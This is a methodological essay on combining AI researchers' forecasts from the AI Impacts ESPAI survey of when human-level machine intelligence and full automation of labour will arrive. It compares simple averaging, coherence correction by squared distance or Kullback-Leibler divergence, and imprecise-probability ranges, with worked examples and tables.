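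Whether severity is a fault depends on what people mean by 0% and 100%. One commenter on *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, thought it would be very strange to type 100% and mean something like 90%, and concluded that these respondents were just overconfident. If so, there is a good case for discounting their answers, which the ordinary mean does without anyone having to pick a cap.

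### One curve for tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues average across the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, but they report HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski thinks the argument for averaging also applies to HLMI and FAOL. If "every task" (HLMI) and "all occupations" (FAOL) describe the same event, then they are also two ways of asking one question.

He puts all the answers together and takes the median. Since more than twice as many people answered about HLMI, he resamples the FAOL answers until the two events have equal weight. Without this step, HLMI would make up 69% of the total. These are the years in which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%:

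| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone (mean, gamma curves) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone (mean, gamma curves) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined (median, flexible curves) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The figures for the separate curves come from Adamczewski, whose 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 date that Grace and colleagues published.

The combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the separate curves. No average of those two curves could do that, because in 2103 the HLMI curve is still below 80% and the FAOL curve is below 50%. An equal average would be below 65%. The early date comes more from the switch to the median, which makes the curve steeper, than from combining the events. Differences between the rows of the table reflect both changes.

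Adamczewski prefers not to quote the 2073 date alone. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. He also wants readers to see how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of the individual forecasts runs from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The narrow band around the average curve in earlier charts showed only how precisely the survey had estimated the mean. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. He is more confident about showing this spread than about any of his other changes, and it would be an improvement under any aggregation rule.

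### An average that nobody believes

The average size of a household is a useful number even though no household contains 2.5 people. Similarly, the average of two incompatible answers can be useful even if it is nobody's belief, so the objection that nobody believes it isn't very damaging when taken literally.

More worryingly, the average depends on how many people got each form. In the example with the HLMI medians, equal groups gave a 50% date 28.6 years away. If two thirds of the respondents had received the fixed-probabilities form, it would have been 25.5 years away, and if two thirds had received the fixed-years form, 32 years, even though the researchers' opinions would be the same in each case. Equal weights are a natural choice for someone who has no idea which form is better, but the list of forms is itself arbitrary, and the forecast would move again if AI Impacts added a third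 way of asking.

The objection is strongest if researchers have no settled opinion until they read the question. Then there is no true belief that averaging could recover by cancelling out errors, and the average describes how people react to two questionnaires. Adamczewski accepts that "purists" might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of saying that experts disagree, but he considers this a rather philosophical point. For him, the practical question is whether to combine the answers or publish them separately, and he argues that scientists constantly combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. He adds that anyone who refuses on principle to combine HLMI with FAOL should also refuse to combine the two question forms, though Grace and colleagues combine those forms without hesitation.

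His main reply is that readers will take away one number whatever the researchers publish, and that if there are two they will choose the one they like. His evidence is the small count of articles citing the survey, which he took from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven of the 20 articles gave a date, and six of those gave only the one for HLMI. Of the 13 that gave neither date, 11 cited no figures from the survey, one cited forecasts for two narrower tasks and one cited only the risk of extinction.

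The count can't show whether authors chose a date to suit their argument. Some may have copied the first date they came to. But Grace and colleagues had put both dates next to each other in their abstract, so presenting the two separate results more clearly probably wouldn't have helped.

This argument supports publishing a combined figure more strongly than it supports believing it. Combining HLMI with FAOL is riskier than combining the two question forms, because HLMI and FAOL may be different events. Only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science, so the combined curve also mixes forecasts that allow for a catastrophe with forecasts that exclude one. A reader who sees only "50% by 2073" would not know that the same survey also produced forecasts of 2047 and 2116. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should stay available.

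Averaging across the two question forms is easiest to defend when the aim is to track changes in opinion. AI Impacts used the same forms in the same proportions in 2022 and 2023, so the mix of forms can't explain why the combined forecast for HLMI was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. A reader can learn from that shift without knowing which form is better, as long as the forms distorted answers in about the same way both years.

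## Second view: correct the answers until they are coherent

The second view is to change only answers that break the rules of probability, and to change them as little as possible. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance and FAOL a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. She can keep both numbers, because FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI. If she had given HLMI 50% and FAOL 30%, at least one number would have to change. Treating the two as one event and averaging them would give 40% in both cases, whether or not her answers conflict.

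People who correct incoherent answers instead of discarding them think the answers still contain information. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give the example of a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain at 40% on the first day, 80% on the second day if the first is wet, and 20% on both days. The first two numbers imply 32% for both days, so the meteorologist has made a mistake somewhere, but probably still knows more about the weather than most people. Lindley and colleagues compare the problem to a surveyor's. If the measured angles of a triangle add up to 181 degrees, the surveyor adjusts them until they add up to 180.

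Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, tried this with college students, who estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but each student's were close to a coherent set of probabilities.

### The coherent approximation principle

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended the idea from one person to a panel. Their coherent approximation principle takes every probability that anyone on the panel gave, q₁ to qₙ, and looks for the coherent set p₁ to pₙ that makes this sum as small as possible:

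(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

Averaging is a special case of correcting the answers. If all the answers are about the same event, coherence requires a single number, and the number with the smallest sum of squared differences from them is their mean. The two question forms gave median chances of 50% and 30% for HLMI within 20 years, so the corrected answer is 40%.

The principle also works when people answer different questions. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* points out that linear averaging needs every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues show what can go wrong when experts skip questions. Alice gives event A a 75% chance and event B 20%. Bob gives A 60% and "A and B" 40%. Chris gives both B and "A and B" 0%. Each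 of them is coherent, but their average is 10% for B and 20% for "A and B", which is impossible. AI Impacts designed ESPAI with this structure, asking some people about HLMI and others about FAOL.

In general, the nearest coherent set is very hard to compute. Thirty yes-or-no events can turn out in about a billion combinations, and a coherent forecast has to be consistent with some set of probabilities for all of them. Osherson and Vardi's own search method took hours on a panel that had answered questions about 30 stock market events. Predd and colleagues found a much faster approximation:

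1. Sort the forecasts into small overlapping groups, such as an event and its opposite, or "A and B" with A and B.
2. Correct one group by least squares and ignore the rest.
3. Go on to the next group, using the corrected numbers, and keep going round until the numbers settle.

On the stock market panel, with 1,598 forecasts, this took about ten seconds. The result may not be fully coherent, because the small groups can miss some conflicts, but no step makes the total Brier score worse.

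In tests on five panels of students, basketball fans and homeowners, correcting each person's own answers improved the average Brier score on every panel. On the stock questions, it fell from 0.309 to 0.273. A theorem guarantees some improvement in this score. The corrected forecasts were also better at telling events that happened from events that didn't, which the theorem does not guarantee. On the stock questions, the raw forecasts were on average 6.4 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't. Correction increased this difference to 10.9 points, and it increased the difference on the other four panels too.

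### Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better

In the 2023 answers to the fixed-years question, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. These numbers come from different respondents, so possibly no one gave both, but suppose that one forecaster did.

Each forecast can be plotted as a point in a square, with the probability of HLMI along the bottom and the probability of FAOL up the side. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, there are three possible outcomes by 2043: neither has arrived (0, 0), only FAOL has arrived (0, 1), or both have arrived (1, 1). The coherent forecasts are the points in the triangle with these corners. The forecast (0.30, 0.02) lies outside the triangle, below the diagonal edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The nearest point in the triangle is (0.16, 0.16), on that edge, so the corrected forecast is 16% for each event.

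This forecast has a better total Brier score than the original whatever happens:

| By 2043 | Total score for 30% and 2% | Total score for 16% and 16% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | 0.0904 | 0.0512 | 0.0392 |
| Both have arrived | 1.4504 | 1.4112 | 0.0392 |
| Only FAOL has arrived | 1.0504 | 0.7312 | 0.3192 |

The proof is geometric, and works for any number of events.

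- The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that stands for what happened.
- Let q be the original forecast, p the nearest coherent one and v any corner. The angle at p between the lines to q and to v is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, one could get closer to q by moving slightly from p towards v, and p would not be the nearest point.
- By Pythagoras, the squared distance from q to v is then at least the squared distance from p to v plus the squared distance from q to p.
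- So the correction improves the total score by at least the squared distance from q to p. In the example this is 0.14² + 0.14² = 0.0392.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti discovered this connection between coherence and squared error. In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce argued from accuracy that rational people must have coherent credences. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a version for every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the best score when they state their real credence. Under any continuous proper rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, while no coherent forecast does.

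The theorem is a good reason not to leave the answers at 30% and 2%, but it isn't a reason to choose 16% in particular. Any shared figure between about 15% and 21% beats the original answers in all three cases, though 16% gives the largest guaranteed improvement.

The guarantee also covers only the total score, so it doesn't help a government that cares only about HLMI. If HLMI arrives by 2043, the correction will have worsened the HLMI forecast's score from 0.49 to 0.71, and the improvement in the FAOL forecast will have made up for it.

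### Why another measure gives 8.6%

Squared distance treats the move from 2% to 16% as the same size as the move from 30% to 16%, but the first multiplies the odds by more than nine and the second divides them by 2.25.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, discuss an alternative that is more sensitive to small probabilities, the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a corrected probability p and an original answer q, it is

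p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the extra penalty that a forecaster should expect for saying q if the real chance is p, under the logarithmic scoring rule. That rule sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. When two answers have to end up at the same number, the sum of their divergences is smallest at the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 0.4286 for 30% and 0.0204 for 2%. Their product is 0.00875, whose square root is 0.0935. Converting those odds back to a probability gives about 8.6% for both HLMI and FAOL, roughly half of what squared distance gives.

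The choice between 16% and 8.6% depends partly on what kind of errors people make. Lindley and colleagues suppose that a person has coherent "true" probabilities, and that each stated number differs from the true one by a random error. Least squares is then the right correction if the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same typical size, and if the analyst has no strong prior opinion about what the person believes. But they think it more reasonable to expect errors of equal size in the logarithm of the odds, because people judge probabilities near 0% or 100% more precisely than those near 50%. Least squares on that scale gives 8.6%.

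If one answer is less reliable than the other, it should move further. Suppose errors about FAOL are typically twice as large, in percentage points, as errors about HLMI. Then the FAOL answer should get a quarter as much weight as the HLMI answer, and the corrected figure is (4 × 30% + 2%)/5, or 24.4%. It isn't obvious which answer about AI is less reliable. Many people may have typed 2% for FAOL to mean "very unlikely" without considering whether 5% would be better, so the figure may not be precise.

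The scoring guarantee holds only if the measure of distance matches the scoring rule. Moving to 8.6% always improves the logarithmic score, by at least 0.198. But if both events happen by 2043, it worsens the total Brier score from 1.45 to 1.67.

The figure also depends on using medians. Osherson and Vardi's principle would use everybody's answers, which amounts to using the means, 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so its mean would count for more and the corrected figure would be about 28%. With equal weights it would be 23.5%. The same survey question can therefore yield figures from 8.6% to 28%, depending on choices that the rules of probability don't determine.

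The other dates need correcting too. At 10 years the medians are 10% for HLMI and 0% for FAOL, and correcting by squared distance moves both to 5%. The last medians are 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. These also conflict, because FAOL must be at least as likely within 50 years as HLMI is within 40, so both move to 30%. The corrected numbers rise from 5% to 16% to 30%, so they need no further correction.

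### Correcting and combining in either order

When experts are incoherent and also disagree, an analyst has to both correct and combine their answers. The analyst can correct each expert's answers and then combine them, or combine the answers first and then correct the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, worked out when the order makes no difference.

In Pettigrew's example, Amira gives a flu pandemic next year a 50% chance and gives no pandemic 10%. Benito says 20% and 60%. Neither pair adds up to 100%. Minimizing squared distance corrects a pair by adding the same amount to both numbers, which turns Amira's into 70% and 30%, and Benito's into 30% and 70%. Minimizing his general form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplies both numbers by the same factor, which gives Amira 83% and 17%, and Benito 25% and 75%.

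There are also two common ways to combine them. One is linear pooling, and the other is geometric pooling, which takes the geometric mean for each possibility and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With equal weight for Amira and Benito, these are the chances of a pandemic:

| Correction | Combination | Correct first | Combine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Linear | 50.0% | 50.0% |
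| Kullback-Leibler | Linear | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Squared distance | Geometric | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Kullback-Leibler | Geometric | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The order doesn't matter in the first and last rows. Squared distance goes with linear pooling because both work by addition, and Kullback-Leibler goes with geometric pooling because both work by multiplication. Pettigrew also considers doing everything in one step, by looking for the coherent forecast with the smallest average distance to all the experts' answers. He proves that, within a large family of distance measures, squared distance is the only one for which this agrees with linear pooling followed by correction. Kullback-Leibler is the only one for which it agrees with geometric pooling in either order, provided one measures the distance from the coherent forecast to the original one. (The divergence from p to q usually differs from the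 divergence from q to p, and only the first direction guarantees a better score.)

Pettigrew thinks the methods should agree because otherwise an analyst would have to pick one of several results without being able to justify the choice. He admits that the theorems alone don't favour either pair, but they do rule out mixing methods from different pairs. Someone who accepts AI Impacts' linear pooling and wants the order not to matter should therefore correct by squared distance, which gives 16% rather than 8.6%.

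However, he proves these results for partitions, which are lists of possibilities where exactly one will come true, such as "pandemic" and "no pandemic". HLMI and FAOL are not a partition, because both can happen. This causes two problems.

Kullback-Leibler corrections depend on which statements the analyst lists. If the list contains only "HLMI arrives" and "FAOL arrives", Pettigrew's version gives √(0.30 × 0.02), or 7.7%. Adding "HLMI does not arrive" and "FAOL does not arrive" raises this to 8.6%. Squared distance gives 16% in both cases. Pettigrew finds a similar ambiguity when experts forecast a pandemic in either of two years, and he takes it as a reason to prefer squared distance and linear pooling.

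Even with squared distance, the result can again depend on whether you average or correct first. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI 60% and FAOL 0%, and another gives HLMI 0% and FAOL 60%. Only the first researcher's answers are incoherent. Averaging first gives 30% for both events, which hides that contradiction and leaves nothing to correct. Correcting first changes the first researcher's answers to 30% and 30% and leaves the second's alone, so the averages are 15% for HLMI and 45% for FAOL.

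### Measuring how incoherent someone is

The distance to the nearest coherent forecast is also a natural measure of incoherence, and Hess and Levine define incoherence this way. With a matching scoring rule, this distance is also the smallest amount by which correcting the answers would improve the forecaster's score. For 30% and 2%, the incoherence is 0.0392 by squared distance and 0.198 by binary Kullback-Leibler divergence. The two measures use different scales, so it makes sense to compare two forecasters only by the same measure.

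The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure incoherence in money. Someone with these credences should be willing to pay 30 cents for a bet that pays $1 if HLMI arrives, and to sell a bet that pays $1 if FAOL arrives for 2 cents. That person loses 28 cents if neither event or both events happen, and $1.28 if only FAOL does. Doubling the bets would double the loss without making the beliefs less coherent, so the loss has to be divided by the amount at stake. Here the sure loss is 28 cents on two $1 bets, or 14 cents per dollar, which matches the 14 percentage points by which each answer has to move. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) credits de Finetti with both the idea of avoiding a sure loss and the idea of avoiding a forecast that another forecast is certain to beat.

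The computer scientist Glauber De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel have used such measures to argue that people should become less incoherent even if they can't become fully coherent. In the example, moving only halfway to the nearest coherent point, to 23% for HLMI and 9% for FAOL, gives three quarters of the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score. But a low incoherence score doesn't show that someone is well informed. A researcher who gives both events a 0% chance is perfectly coherent but may be badly wrong.

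Researchers have also tested whether a group's forecasts improve when its more coherent members get more weight. ESPAI is poorly suited to this kind of weighting because it gives little information about how coherent any one person is.

### What can go wrong

The nearest coherent forecast may not be the one the expert would choose after noticing the conflict. An expert who gave 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL might realize they had forgotten the hardest jobs and lower HLMI to 2%. Another might raise FAOL to 30%. Both changes make sense, but neither gives the nearest coherent forecast, which is 16% for both. Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained that the theory of probability reveals inconsistencies but "gives no guidance for choosing" how to remove them. He thought people remove them by giving up the opinions they feel unsure of.

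The problem is worse when the respondent misunderstood the question. Some ESPAI respondents seem to have divided 100 points among the three dates. Suppose one of them typed 50%, 30% and 20%, meaning a 50% chance by the first date, 80% by the second and 100% by the third. The nearest answers that don't fall from one date to the next are 33% for all three, which is coherent but nothing like what the person meant.

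Lindley and colleagues agree that one could often ask respondents to resolve their own contradictions, but they prefer a formal model because it requires the analyst to state which answers are less reliable, and by how much. To judge this, they suggest asking for an upper and a lower limit with each probability, which AI Impacts did not do. Still, interviewing thousands of researchers again would be hard, and a mechanical correction takes little work. It seems a reasonable way to make existing data usable, as long as nobody presents the result as the researchers' considered opinion.

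A more serious problem arises if the rule that FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI doesn't fit what people had in mind. If "task" made them think of narrower work than "occupation" did, machines could achieve HLMI in their sense without FAOL, so forecasts of 30% and 2% might be coherent. The square then has a fourth possible corner, (1, 0), and the guarantee no longer holds. If that outcome happens, the original forecast scores 0.49 and the "corrected" one 0.73.

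An analyst can loosen the rule instead of dropping it, for example by allowing up to a 10% chance of HLMI without FAOL. The nearest permitted forecast is then 21% for HLMI and 11% for FAOL. Another difference matters less: only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent both events. FAOL then has to be at least 90% as likely as HLMI, and the corrected figures are 17.6% for HLMI and 15.8% for FAOL, still close to 16%. So the correction depends mainly on how people understood "task" and "occupation", which we can't learn from the survey data.

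Finally, each individual's answers contain almost nothing to correct. Each respondent saw one form of the question and answered about either HLMI or FAOL, so all of them may be coherent except those whose probabilities fell over time. Pettigrew limits his analysis to people whose credences really are incoherent, and leaves out cases where flawed measurement only makes them look that way. Lindley and colleagues' model allows for flawed measurement, but it assumes that the answers come from one person.

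Defenders can reply that Osherson and Vardi designed their principle for panels whose members answer different questions. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the HLMI group's average should also be close to what the FAOL group would have said about HLMI. That is enough to correct the averages, but not to detect contradictions that averaging hides, like those of the researcher who said 60% and 0%. How to combine the opinions of people who have considered different questions is also an unsolved problem. In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (2022), Pettigrew considers four proposals and argues that none of them works.

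Lindley and colleagues describe another approach, in which the analyst treats the experts' answers as evidence about the world, like readings from an instrument, and uses them to update their own forecast. This doesn't require guessing anyone's true beliefs. In one of their examples, an analyst who starts at 50% hears an expert say 67% and concludes that the chance is 75%, because this expert tends to be too cautious. Doing the same for HLMI would require knowing how AI researchers' long-range forecasts relate to what later happens, and there is no record of that for an event nobody has yet observed.

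## Third view: let experts answer in ranges

Suppose an AI researcher would give a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years under one form of the question and 50% under the other. She may believe only that the chance is somewhere in between. If so, she has no exact opinion for averaging or correction to recover, and the remedy is to let her answer with a range.

### Why people struggle to name one number

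A range can mean several things. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2017) points out that someone may have an exact credence but be unable to report it. Given five seconds to estimate the chance of getting 425 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, even a person who knows the formula will only manage something like "less than 1%". In other cases the belief has no exact value, just as a cloud has no exact edge, and more time or better introspection would not produce one. Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing these cases. Only a belief with no exact value is an imprecise credence in the full sense.

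Vague words also cause problems, because two researchers may both call HLMI by 2043 "unlikely" when one means 5% and the other 30%. Some official bodies deal with this by attaching a numerical range to each phrase. For *Microbiological safety of aged meat*, a 2023 opinion of the European Food Safety Authority, five experts judged how certain they were of five statements. They could use the standard ranges on the authority's probability scale or any other range, and then reached a consensus by discussion.

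People also round their answers. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten types 30% for anything from 25% to 35%, and 50% for anything from 45% to 55%. These intervals don't overlap, so ordinary rounding can't explain the difference between the two HLMI medians. Rounding matters more near zero. AI Impacts discusses a study by Karger and colleagues, who showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of human extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts doubts that its own median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster comes from rounding up such tiny numbers, because someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. But many of the 0% and 1% answers may well stand for small fractions of a percent, and so could the 0% chance that some researchers gave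 FAOL within ten years.

Finally, people can answer "50%" to mean "I have no idea" instead of "as likely as not". The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have studied this use. Only the fixed-years question allows it, because the fixed-probabilities question supplies the 50% itself. But it can't explain the gap at 20 years, because extra answers of 50% would raise the fixed-years median of 30% towards the other group's median.

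### Buying prices, selling prices and committees

The statistician Peter Walley defined probability ranges in terms of bets, and *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) uses his definition. If a bet pays $1 when HLMI arrives by 2043, someone with a credence of exactly 40% will buy it for anything less than 40 cents and sell it for anything more. Someone whose range is 30–50% will buy it below 30 cents, sell it above 50 cents, and do neither at prices in between.

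- The **lower probability** is the highest price at which she is willing to buy, here 30%.
- The **upper probability** is the lowest price at which she is willing to sell, here 50%.

If the two prices are equal, she has an ordinary exact credence. If they are $0 and $1, she won't bet at any price, which represents complete ignorance. The upper probability of an event is 100% minus the lower probability that it does not happen.

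Kriegler and colleagues stress that a range is supposed to express a doubt that doesn't average out to a single probability. If an expert says how likely each value in the range is to be the "right" probability, her doubt does average out. For example, if she thinks that every value from 30% to 50% is equally likely to be right, she should bet at the average, 40%.

Levi and Joyce use a set of complete probability assignments, which holds more information than a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions about everything. The expert believes whatever all the members agree on. For arrival dates, each member would hold one arrival curve for HLMI and another for FAOL. If the members' probabilities for 2043 run from 20% to 60% for both events, we can't tell from the two ranges whether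 the expert thinks FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI. If every member thinks so, the expert does too, but we can see that only from the set.

The main argument for allowing such beliefs is that evidence can be too thin to support an exact number. Most people would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin they know to be fair and for a bent coin they have never seen tossed. Joyce thinks an exact 50% is a mistake for the bent coin, because it treats some possible biases as ruled out when there is no evidence against them. Defenders of exact credences reply that the two beliefs differ in how they should respond to new evidence. Ten heads in a row should hardly change anyone's mind about the fair coin but should change it a lot about the bent one. This suggests another way to find out how firm an expert's HLMI forecast is, by asking how far a particular piece of news would move it.

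### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that nobody can explain how a rational person with a range should act. He imagines someone whose range for an event is 10–80%. The event could be HLMI by 2043. She knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if HLMI arrives and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if HLMI arrives and loses $10 if it doesn't.

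Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Bet A is attractive to anyone who gives HLMI less than 60%, and Bet B to anyone who gives it more than 40%, so anyone with an exact credence would take at least one of them. But her range of 10–80% runs from well below 40% to well above 60%. It seems natural to say that she may accept or refuse each bet as she likes, but then she may refuse both and pass up a certain $5.

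She could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. Elga answers that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If her evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to justify valuing a $100 ticket on HLMI at exactly $45.

Elga later accepted that his argument fails against one rule. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) considers a person who thinks ahead and picks the option whose worst expected result across her range is least bad. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because Bet B loses $7.50 on average if the chance of HLMI is 10%, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, accepting Bet B as well guarantees her $5, so she takes both. Oddly, though, the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

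Others think Elga asked too much. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's argument. The dispute has limited bearing on surveys, because Elga's thesis is about perfectly rational people. He allows that less ideal people may need a theory of how to act on ranges. An AI researcher who spends 15 minutes on a questionnaire is not perfectly rational in his sense. She can type a number without having an exact credence, even if she ought to have one.

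### A coin that makes a range wider

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle about learning. Your friend knows whether some claim is true, and you have no idea. She paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. She tosses the coin and it lands with "true" showing.

Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in the claim. If your credence in the claim was 0–100%, your credence in heads has widened to that whole range. The same would have happened if "false" had come up. Statisticians call this widening dilation.

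White finds it absurd that a word you can't interpret should make you give up a reasonable credence of 50%. Giving it up also seems to violate the Reflection Principle, that your credence now should match what you expect it to be later. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs.

The best reply is that the word on the coin is evidence about heads for almost everybody. Someone who is 30% confident in the claim should lower their probability of heads to 30% on seeing "true" and raise it to 70% on seeing "false". Only someone who is exactly 50% confident can ignore the word. Committee members who disagree about the claim will therefore disagree about heads, even though each reasons correctly. The committee's range for heads is 0–100% after either word, but the members most confident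 in the claim are the most confident in heads after "true" and the least confident after "false".

Dilation makes it harder to read a narrow range as a sign of good evidence, since learning more can widen the range. A range of 0–100%, which expresses complete ignorance, causes another problem because it can never narrow. Suppose that an expert sees evidence three times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2043 as if it isn't. This multiplies the odds by three, so a range of 20–60% becomes 43–82%. But 0–100% remains 0–100%, because no evidence can move a probability of 0% or 100%. A range that excludes these extremes avoids the problem. If an expert started at 1–99%, ten independent pieces of evidence like this would move her whole range above 99.8%. A survey that invites ranges should probably discourage people from answering "0–100%" unless they mean that nothing could change their minds.

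### Can anyone reward an honest range?

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward forecasters for stating their real credence, but they are hard to extend to ranges like 20–60%.

- If the rule scores the endpoint nearer to the outcome, "0–100%" gets a perfect score every time.
- If it scores the endpoint farther from the outcome, the expert can always do at least as well by naming a single number inside the range.
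- If it averages the scores of the two endpoints, 20–60% scores 0.40 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. The midpoint, 40%, scores 0.36 and 0.16, and lower is better.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if answering honestly is the only way to get the best expected score. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows that no rule giving a single number as the score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) gives a short proof of a related result for yes-or-no events. The proof assumes that the scores of exact probabilities change smoothly from the worst possible to the best, and that no coherent answer, whether a number or a range, is dominated by another answer that sometimes scores better and never scores worse.

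1. Let r be the score that the range gets if HLMI arrives.
2. As an exact probability rises from 0% to 100%, its score if HLMI arrives passes through every value from worst to best. So some exact probability p also scores r.
3. If p and the range had different scores when HLMI doesn't arrive, the one with the better score would dominate the other, which the second assumption forbids.
4. So p and the range get the same score whatever happens.

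An expert who cares only about her score therefore has no reason to give the range instead of p. Schoenfield concludes that if accuracy is the only source of rules for rational belief, no evidence can require anyone to have an imprecise credence. For ranges centred on 50%, she reaches this conclusion even if the scores aren't numbers. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use the result of Seidenfeld and his coauthors to argue that Joyce can't keep both his accuracy-based theory and his imprecise credences. Still, Schoenfield doesn't think everyone must have a precise credence, such as 0.63451, about who will be the next president. She suggests that it may sometimes be indeterminate what a person's opinion is.

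Later researchers have also considered who will use the forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a range relative to a decision. They find that good scores and good calibration go together for exact forecasts, but not always for ranges. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that forecasters can't resolve their own indecision, so decision makers have to share their preferences with them. For example, a ministry might announce that it will plan for the worst case within each range.

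This is not a serious obstacle for ESPAI. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 whatever they answered, so nobody had a financial reason to narrow or widen a range. It is a bigger obstacle for a forecasting tournament that pays for accuracy.

Some evidence also suggests that unrewarded ranges contain useful information. Lyon asked 350 people on Mechanical Turk to give a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess for each of 30 events, from album sales to the Academy Awards, that would be settled within a month. He averaged the best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower ranges. Someone who said 30–50% got a weight of 0.8, and someone who said 10–90% got 0.2. Compared with equal weights, this improved the Brier score by 7.6% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 11.1%. Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses reduced the improvement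 to 4.8%, so a survey would do best to ask for both ranges and best guesses. It is unknown whether people who give narrower ranges are also more accurate when forecasting decades ahead.

### Combining ranges

Suppose that three experts give these ranges for HLMI by 2043. The lower rows show four ways to combine them:

| | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5% | 15% |
| Emil | 30% | 50% |
| Farah | 70% | 95% |
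| Envelope | 5% | 95% |
| Averaged endpoints, equal weights | 35% | 53% |
| Averaged endpoints, weights up to 50% above or below equal | 24% | 67% |
| Averaged endpoints, weights from zero to double | 13% | 80% |

The envelope runs from the lowest lower probability that any expert gives to the highest upper one. It includes every expert's range, but a new expert can widen it and never narrow it, and a single answer of "0–100%" makes it useless. In a survey of hundreds of AI researchers, it would almost certainly cover the whole scale.

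Averaging the endpoints gives a tidier range of 35–53%, but Dana and Farah both consider every number in it wrong. Three experts who all answered "35–53%" would produce the same result, so a reader couldn't tell whether the panel agreed or was deeply split.

The last two rows use a compromise from Kriegler and colleagues. Because they don't know how much weight each expert deserves, they choose the weights twice, once to make the lower average as low as possible and once to make the upper average as high as possible. For Dana, Emil and Farah, no weight can more than double. The lowest average gives Dana two thirds of the weight and Emil one third, which comes to 13%. The combined range now reflects the experts' disagreement as well as each person's own uncertainty, and no one person decides an endpoint alone.

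Kriegler and colleagues also tried a rule that Robert Nau proposed in 2002, which starts from the bets the experts would accept. The group can't just accept every expert's bets, because an outsider could profit from their disagreements. Dana will sell a $1 bet on HLMI for 20 cents and Farah will buy it for 60, so an outsider could buy from Dana, sell to Farah and keep 40 cents. When Kriegler and colleagues compared several rules, averaging handled outlying experts best.

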